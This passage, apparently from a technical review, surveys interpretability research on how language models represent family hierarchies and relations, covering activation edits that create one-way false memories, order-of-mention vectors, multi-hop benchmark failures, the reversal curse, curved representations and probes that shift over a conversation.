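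A sparse set of keys and values that is enough to answer the questions may not be the set the model normally uses. At some stages of the pruning, Qin and colleagues found that retrieval worked with only the keys and values they had kept, and also with only those they had removed. The model evidently stores the links between names and roles more than once.

### A one-way false memory

If names and roles have separate indexes, a researcher should be able to change one without changing the other. Answering "Who is Alice's daughter?" requires the index from the name Alice to her role and the index from Beth's role to the name Beth. Answering "Who is Beth's mother?" requires the other two indexes, from the name Beth to her role and from Alice's role to the name Alice.

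Qin and colleagues replaced the values in Alice's role-to-name pairs with the corresponding values for Daisy, leaving Alice's keys unchanged. Gemma-3-27B still named Beth as Alice's daughter but now named Daisy as Beth's mother, which is inconsistent. A model that stored "Alice is Beth's mother" as one item and read it in either direction should have changed both answers or neither.

Answers to yes-or-no questions change differently, as expected if the model produces them by comparing roles. When asked whether Beth's mother is Daisy and whether Daisy's daughter is Beth, the model answered yes both times after the keys in Alice's name-to-role pairs were replaced with Daisy's keys.

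Similar edits had predictable effects in most settings and models, but they sometimes failed for comparisons of speed and for the spatial orderings. Qin and colleagues again suspect duplicates, because if unedited pairs still link the role to Alice, the model has two candidate names.

### Roles or order of mention

The family prompts used for the Eve and role-swap tests always mention the person at the top first, the middle person second and the person at the bottom third. The vector that moves Daisy from top to bottom therefore also moves her from first to third. The model might be encoding order of mention rather than family role, and storing the family relations elsewhere as links between the first, second and third person.

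The tests of position don't rule this out, because Alice is still the first person mentioned when extra spaces are added. The Eve experiment even suggests that the label carries fairly little information. When the model computes the activation on the first "Eve", the only preceding text is "Daisy has daughter". The activation can encode that a second person has appeared and that she is the first one's daughter, but not that she will turn out to be in the middle of a family of three.

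An order label would still be independent of names and work with the three stages of retrieval, but it would contain no information about the hierarchy. The published role-swap experiments can't show whether the vector encodes order or generation, because they always estimate it on prompts with the same relations as the prompt they edit. A better test would apply the same vector to "Alice has mother Beth; Beth has mother Carol", in which the first person is at the bottom. If the vector encodes order, Alice and Carol should exchange roles as before. If it encodes generation, adding it to Alice would push her below the bottom generation, and the exchange should fail.

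There is independent evidence that models use order of mention to find stated facts. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists such as "Petra eats the buckwheat. Freya eats the amaranth" and recorded the activation at the end of a question about one of the people. The proposal is again a sum:

$$h(\text{question}) \approx \text{part for the prompt} + \text{part for the fact's place in the list}$$

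The average difference between the model's representations of questions about the second fact and questions about the first gives a vector from the first position to the second. In a new list where Petra comes first and Freya second, adding this vector to a question about Petra should make the model answer with Freya's food. With lists of four facts, such vectors led the model to the intended fact in 84% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma-3-4B and 36% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random vectors almost never did.

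Zhou also measured how well the sum fits. In the three models, place in the list accounted for 66%, 29% and 49% of the variation between questions, and the person's identity accounted for none. When the same two facts appeared in reverse order, the vector between the questions about the two people pointed in almost the opposite direction.

These places refer to the order of the facts, not the order of the people. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but the subject of the second fact, and in at least 96% of cases the activation for a question about her was closer to the pattern for second place than to the pattern for third. For facts with two people, such as "Alice loves Bob", the activations were organised by the fact and by which of the two people was the answer.

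Zhou's result resembles the separate mother-daughter pairs that the Eve experiment gave evidence against. In the family, Beth would then have two labels, one as the daughter in the first fact and one as the mother in the second. The results may differ because Zhou's facts don't form chains, so the model doesn't have to recognise the same person in two of them. Zhou also changes the question's activation shortly before the answer, whereas Qin and colleagues change what the question can retrieve from the sentences. A model could label each person once and still use the order of the facts to find the right sentence.

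### Branches, distractors and the missing step

A chain of three people leaves out much of what makes a hierarchy difficult. Nobody in these families has two daughters, so the experiments don't show how a model answers when one role has two others directly below it. Every sentence is also relevant to the main questions, whereas *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) studied two-step questions over stated facts with distracting information in the prompt. It found that the pretrained Llama2-7B guessed evenly among the candidates, but that very little fine-tuning taught it a correct method. The models Qin and colleagues studied are newer, and several are much larger, but their success on three people does not show that they could find the right two links among twenty.

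In Zhou's lists of up to eight facts, the vectors for neighbouring positions were closer together further down the list, and edits worked most reliably on the first fact. If the labels for people behave the same way, they would be harder to tell apart in longer descriptions of larger families.

The middle stage of the account is the least explored. The experiments show that the model maps names to roles and roles to names, but not how it gets from the middle role to the top one, or which layers do this. A grandmother question needs two such steps before the model can retrieve a name. Qin and colleagues suggest that larger models do better partly because they have more capacity for these intermediate steps, and that writing out reasoning may help for the same reason. Written steps can also change what the model has stored. Once the model has written that Beth's mother is Alice, the next step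 can use that sentence's keys and values.

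## Where linear accounts of hierarchy fall short

Probes for ancestry, depth and distance suggest that a model gives each member of a tree a position, whereas mosaic experiments suggest that it stores separate links and combines them when prompted. These findings come from different models, trees and tokens, so the apparent conflict may not be real.

### Links or coordinates

| | Baek and colleagues | Dawes and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
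|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1-70B, then five models for patching | Six Qwen-based models, 1.5 to 14 billion parameters | 11 models, 0.6 to 70 billion parameters |
| Tree | A family shaped like the Kennedys | Three or seven numbered nodes in a drawing | Three people in two sentences |
| Source of activations | A name in the question | Node numbers in the final answer | The sentences before the question |
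| Test of use | Patching a subspace | Removing a subspace | Exchanging whole activations |

The most important difference may be which tokens the activations came from. Qin and colleagues edited activations computed before the model reaches the question, while Dawes and colleagues took theirs from the end of a response of up to 2,000 tokens, which for the reasoning models included written working. By then, even a model that had stored only links could have worked out where each node belongs. The drawing's layout also shows some of the depth information, which a model that reads "Beth has daughter Carol" has to infer.

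A probe can also find a coordinate that the model never uses. A mosaic puts links and coordinates in conflict to test which determines the answer. Even if the links determine it, the model may still use coordinates when nothing contradicts them, and in some family trees the coordinates did seem to affect the answers.

Both accounts could therefore be right if models store links while reading and compute positions later. To test this directly, researchers could describe seven people in sentences and find the direction for depth in the activations on their names. They could then shift one person's activations along that direction, without changing any links, and ask the model who else is in that person's generation. A model that only follows links should give the same answer as before.

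Tree size could also affect whether a model uses coordinates. Following links takes one lookup per step, while comparing two coordinates takes one comparison however far apart the people are. With only three people, a model gains little from computing coordinates.

### Larger families in the prompt

So, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Deep Relational Reasoning?*, tested three models on families of 10, 20 and 40 people. The prompts listed facts such as "P1 is P9's mother" in random order, and their example for ten people contains 24 of these. For most relations, the model had to fill in a table of ones and zeros showing, for instance, who is whose grandson. DeepSeek-R1 writes out long reasoning first, and DeepSeek-V3 does not. These are their average F1 scores, which penalise both missed and invented relationships:

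| Relation | V3, 10 people | V3, 20 people | R1, 10 people | R1, 20 people | R1, 40 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a sister | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Grandson | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Aunt | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Paternal great-aunt | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

The third model, GPT-4o, did about as badly as V3.

The zeros for 40 people make the failure look worse than it is, because a table of grandsons for 40 people has 1,600 entries and So and colleagues gave any incomplete or malformed table a score of zero. The question about sisters needs only one entry per person, and R1 still scored 0.89 on it. V3's scores on that question mean little, because if half the people have a sister, answering "yes" for everyone would score 0.67.

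Some of the trouble with great-aunts may arise because the benchmark defines "paternal great-aunt" differently from ordinary English, where it means an aunt of one's father. The benchmark's formula counts the sisters of either grandfather, so it includes the mother's father's sisters and leaves out the father's mother's sisters.

Recent models are good at finding individual links. Late-2026 models such as Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol score about 95% on NC-Bench's *Relationship tree*, a small benchmark in which models extract a family and relationship tree from literary prose. But the task does not require them to combine links much.

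*ImplicitHop* (2026) tests how well models combine facts without written reasoning. Each prompt hides a chain of facts about invented names among 16 decoy chains that use the same relations. Models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families answered at least 94% of questions correctly for chains of up to three steps. At six steps, Kimi answered 29% correctly and the other two scored at chance.

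This drop is too steep to come from small independent errors at each step, which would leave a model that is right 94% of the time over three steps still right about 88% of the time over six. The models seem to run out of layers, because each lookup has to finish before the next can start. A model that computed coordinates while reading would have the same problem, because it would need Beth's position from an earlier layer to compute Carol's. So the drop doesn't show whether models use links or coordinates, but it does suggest that they have no ready-made map of a six-step chain.

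Accuracy fell even sooner on synthetic graphs. The same three models named a neighbour of the starting node 99 to 100% of the time, but a node two steps away only 9 to 40% of the time. Another 12 models, with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern. Branching, which the three-person families in the mosaic experiments lack, is a likely reason. Each step of a chain has one answer, but a node in a graph can have several neighbours, and the model has to keep track of which nodes are nearer.

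Training also matters. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models trained from scratch that had to follow a link from one person to another and then retrieve a birth year. Eight-billion-parameter transformers trained on a trillion tokens scored about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over the other models. Different wordings and answer formats did not help. However, *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026) reports that presentation does affect how well models reason about kinship questions, so scores from one format may not carry over to another.

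These limits apply mainly to answers without written reasoning. The gap between R1 and V3 suggests that writing out the steps helps a great deal, although the two models also differ in their training. More recent models can still need a lot of written reasoning. In *Low logical reasoning performance of GPT-5.2 at medium and high reasoning effort*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that GPT-5.2 needed its highest reasoning setting to match GPT-5.1 on questions about lineage graphs. This was one person's test, and newer models have since replaced both.

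### Chains of stored facts

Models combine facts from training much less reliably than facts from the prompt. When the models in *ImplicitHop* had to recall every fact in a chain, they correctly answered 37 to 64% of two-step questions and at most 12% of questions with four or more steps, even though they knew each fact separately. When the prompt stated the same kind of facts using real names, they correctly answered 36 to 71% of six-step questions, more than with invented names. Memory evidently helps even when it isn't enough by itself, perhaps because real names make some of the decoys implausible.

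One might expect chains to be hard if recall works through affine maps, because their errors add up. Suppose a map $Wx + b$ takes each person's vector to the next person's with a small error $e_i$ at step $i$. The second step then starts from a slightly wrong vector and carries the mistake forward:

$$\hat{x}_1 = x_1 + e_1, \qquad \hat{x}_2 = x_2 + e_2 + We_1, \qquad \hat{x}_3 = x_3 + e_3 + We_2 + W^2e_1$$

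Here $x_i$ is the correct vector after step $i$ and $\hat{x}_i$ is the vector that the maps produce. If each step adds an error of 0.1 in a direction where $W$ doubles lengths, the total error is 0.1 after one step, 0.3 after two and 0.7 after three. If $W$ halves lengths in that direction, the total never exceeds 0.2. Replacing each output with the vector of the nearest person before the next step can also remove errors. A language model does something similar when it writes down the intermediate name.

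Accumulated error is probably not the main reason language models fail, though, because they lose so much accuracy on the second of two facts they know. Earlier research summarised in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models often retrieve the intermediate person correctly, but higher layers then fail to use it. When asked for the mother of someone's wife, a model may identify the wife only after the layers that could look up her mother.

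The order of layers is not the only obstacle, because a looped transformer, which runs its layers more than once, can also fail. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested one on a synthetic corpus, using questions whose intermediate entity never appeared in a two-step training example. The looped transformer answered almost none of them, and a standard transformer did no better. Zhang and Chen then built a looped design called Baton, which passes the intermediate entity to the second loop in the form of a token's initial vector. Two of its three variants answered nearly every question when trained only on the answers.

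The form of the intermediate result therefore matters, as expected if the output of one lookup isn't a suitable input for the next. Maps estimated from a model's derivatives have the same mismatch between output and input. But passing on the result in a suitable form doesn't fully solve the problem. When Zhang and Chen trained Baton to predict every token, as language models normally do, its accuracy on these questions rose and then declined because of the second step, even though the model could still recall both facts.

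Other training methods also help. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trains a model to do intermediate reasoning internally, and on two-step questions the model did about as well as models that write out their reasoning. The weakness therefore seems to come from how models usually learn rather than from a fixed limit of transformers.

### Facts recalled in reverse

A model that has learned who someone's mother is may be unable to name the mother's child. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It named the parent in 79% of cases, but given the parent, it named the celebrity in only 33%. Celebrities are much more famous than their parents, so this gap could reflect how often each name appears in training text. The researchers therefore also fine-tuned models on invented facts stated in one direction, and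 the models could not answer the reversed questions.

If "has mother" were a fixed offset $v$, subtracting $v$ from the mother's vector would give the child, so a model could use the same fact to name either person from the other. Models' failure to do this counts against the idea that stored facts are fixed offsets. It makes more sense if the model stores each answer with its subject, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' theory. Learning that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer would then change what the model retrieves for him but not for her.

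When a fact is stated in the text, however, capable models can use it in both directions. After reading "Alice has daughter Beth", they can say who Beth's mother is. The two directions are still partly separate, since the one-way false memories of Qin and colleagues changed one answer but not its inverse. In an unedited model, though, the description supplies the information for both directions.

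### Circles, curves and trees

A single concept direction can only represent a quantity that goes up or down. Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A straight line can't keep every pair of consecutive days equally close, because the week wraps around from Sunday to Monday.

When the days of the week lie on a circle, a linear map can take each day to the next, but adding a fixed offset cannot. The map rotates the circle by a seventh of a turn, and a rotation is multiplication by a matrix.

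Depth could be curved too, and a probe trained on small trees would not reveal it. Suppose each level of a family lies 45 degrees further round a circle, and a linear probe computes $1 - x + y$:

| Depth | Position $(x, y)$ | Probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 |
| 3 | (−0.71, 0.71) | 2.4 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | 2 |

The probe is perfect on three levels but fails on the next two. This could partly explain why the depth probe of Dawes and colleagues transferred only weakly from small trees to deeper ones. They also note that linear probes may miss nonlinear structure.

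Steering has a related problem. The probe assigns depth 1 to (0.5, 0.5), the point halfway between depth 0 and depth 2, but this point lies inside the circle, where no activation would fall in normal use. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found this effect in Llama 3.2. They gave the model lists of numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, and after about 100 numbers its predictions matched the distribution. As the mean varied from 300 to 700, the activations followed a curve.

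Sarfati and colleagues then tried to change the model's predicted mean from 300 to 500 by moving its activations in a straight line towards those for 700. The mean reached 500, but the predictions became much more spread out than they should have been. Moving along the curve kept the spread close to its original value. They also added the change in activations for a different mean to the change for a different spread, but the result did not match the activations for distributions in which both had changed.

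Linear methods still worked over short distances. A set of linear probes identified the mean with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last, but a probe trained to separate two neighbouring means worked only for values close to those two. The task was also purely numerical, whereas a family has no role halfway between mother and daughter. An edit that moves a person all the way from one role to another can therefore end at a normal activation even if the roles lie on a curve.

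Hyperbolic space offers another way to represent trees. Each level of a binary tree has twice as many items as the level above, but a circle on a flat page grows only in proportion to its radius, so the lower branches become crowded. In hyperbolic space, the circumference is $2\pi\sinh r$ instead of $2\pi r$, which at a radius of 10 is about 69,000 instead of 63. A tree therefore fits into very few hyperbolic dimensions with little distortion.

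If a two-dimensional hyperbolic probe fits a language model's activations better than a two-dimensional flat one, that doesn't show the activations are hyperbolic, because the flat probe may have too few dimensions. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and a flat space with one dimension per edge of a tree can reproduce the number of steps between any two items exactly as a squared distance. An editing experiment would be more convincing. If the activations are hyperbolic, moving them along hyperbolic paths should change the model's answers more cleanly than moving them in straight lines.

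### Directions that reverse during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. In Gemma 3 27B, they found one that separated them well at the start of a conversation. When the user announced "opposite day" and the model began giving false answers, incorrect answers moved to the "factual" side and correct answers moved to the other side.

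The direction might have reflected only which answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe that also had to work on opposite day. They replayed a scripted conversation in which the model makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The probe still worked for general science questions, but its readings reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's accuracy on questions about chakras also fell from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

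In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Stories clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. The readings changed somewhat less over a conversation in the smaller 12B model, and hardly at all in the 4B model. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a change in what the model knows. If so, the direction may consistently represent what is true for the current role, and it would be a mistake to interpret it as what is true in the world. They also found that adding the same steering vector at different points in a conversation could have opposite effects.

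These experiments concern factuality and ethics, so they don't show that directions for depth or family roles are unstable. The vectors that swap family roles transfer between prompts, but those prompts are all short and similar. A fair test would estimate a depth direction early in a long conversation and use it again after the user has corrected who is whose mother.

### Properties inherited by similarity

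A hierarchy is useful because what holds for a category usually holds for its members. If all birds have some property, robins and penguins should both have it. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2025) tested whether language models make this inference, using made-up properties. Four models, with two to nine billion parameters, were told that birds are "daxable" and asked whether robins are too. In half of the 4,032 pairs, the second item was not a member of the category, though the two could be very similar. By one measure, based on human judgements of objects, bees and gazelles are very similar to birds.

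The models' answers matched the taxonomy in 79 to 90% of cases, but the models were also more likely to output "yes" when the two items were similar. The correlation between the probability of "yes" and similarity was 0.59 to 0.68 when similarity was based on human judgements, and 0.26 to 0.42 when it was based on word meanings.

Park and colleagues' geometry of concepts doesn't predict that a model will treat robins and penguins differently when it decides whether a property carries over. In their account, every bird word has the same dot product with the vector for "bird", so a model that relied only on this number would treat the two alike. The vectors could still have that geometry, but the model must also use something else.

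Rodriguez and colleagues searched for a subspace that determines whether the model treats one item as a kind of another. They trained a rotation of the activations so that copying part of the rotated activations from a prompt about birds and robins into one about birds and orchids would change the answer from no to yes. They then tested the subspace on harder pairs, which were either dissimilar members of a category or similar non-members. The share of copies that had the predicted effect fell from 80–85% to 63–67% when similarity was based on human judgements, but only from 86–90% to 81–85% when it was based on word meanings.

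Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' representations mix taxonomy with similarity. The drop may make this mixing look greater than it is, because the models probably answer the harder pairs less reliably, and no subspace can be expected to correct that. Membership also seems to matter more than similarity. On average, the models favoured "yes" for most groups of members, including dissimilar ones, but rarely for similar non-members. People don't reason purely by taxonomy either. In experiments by the psychologist Steven Sloman, people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than to penguins, although they agreed that both are birds.
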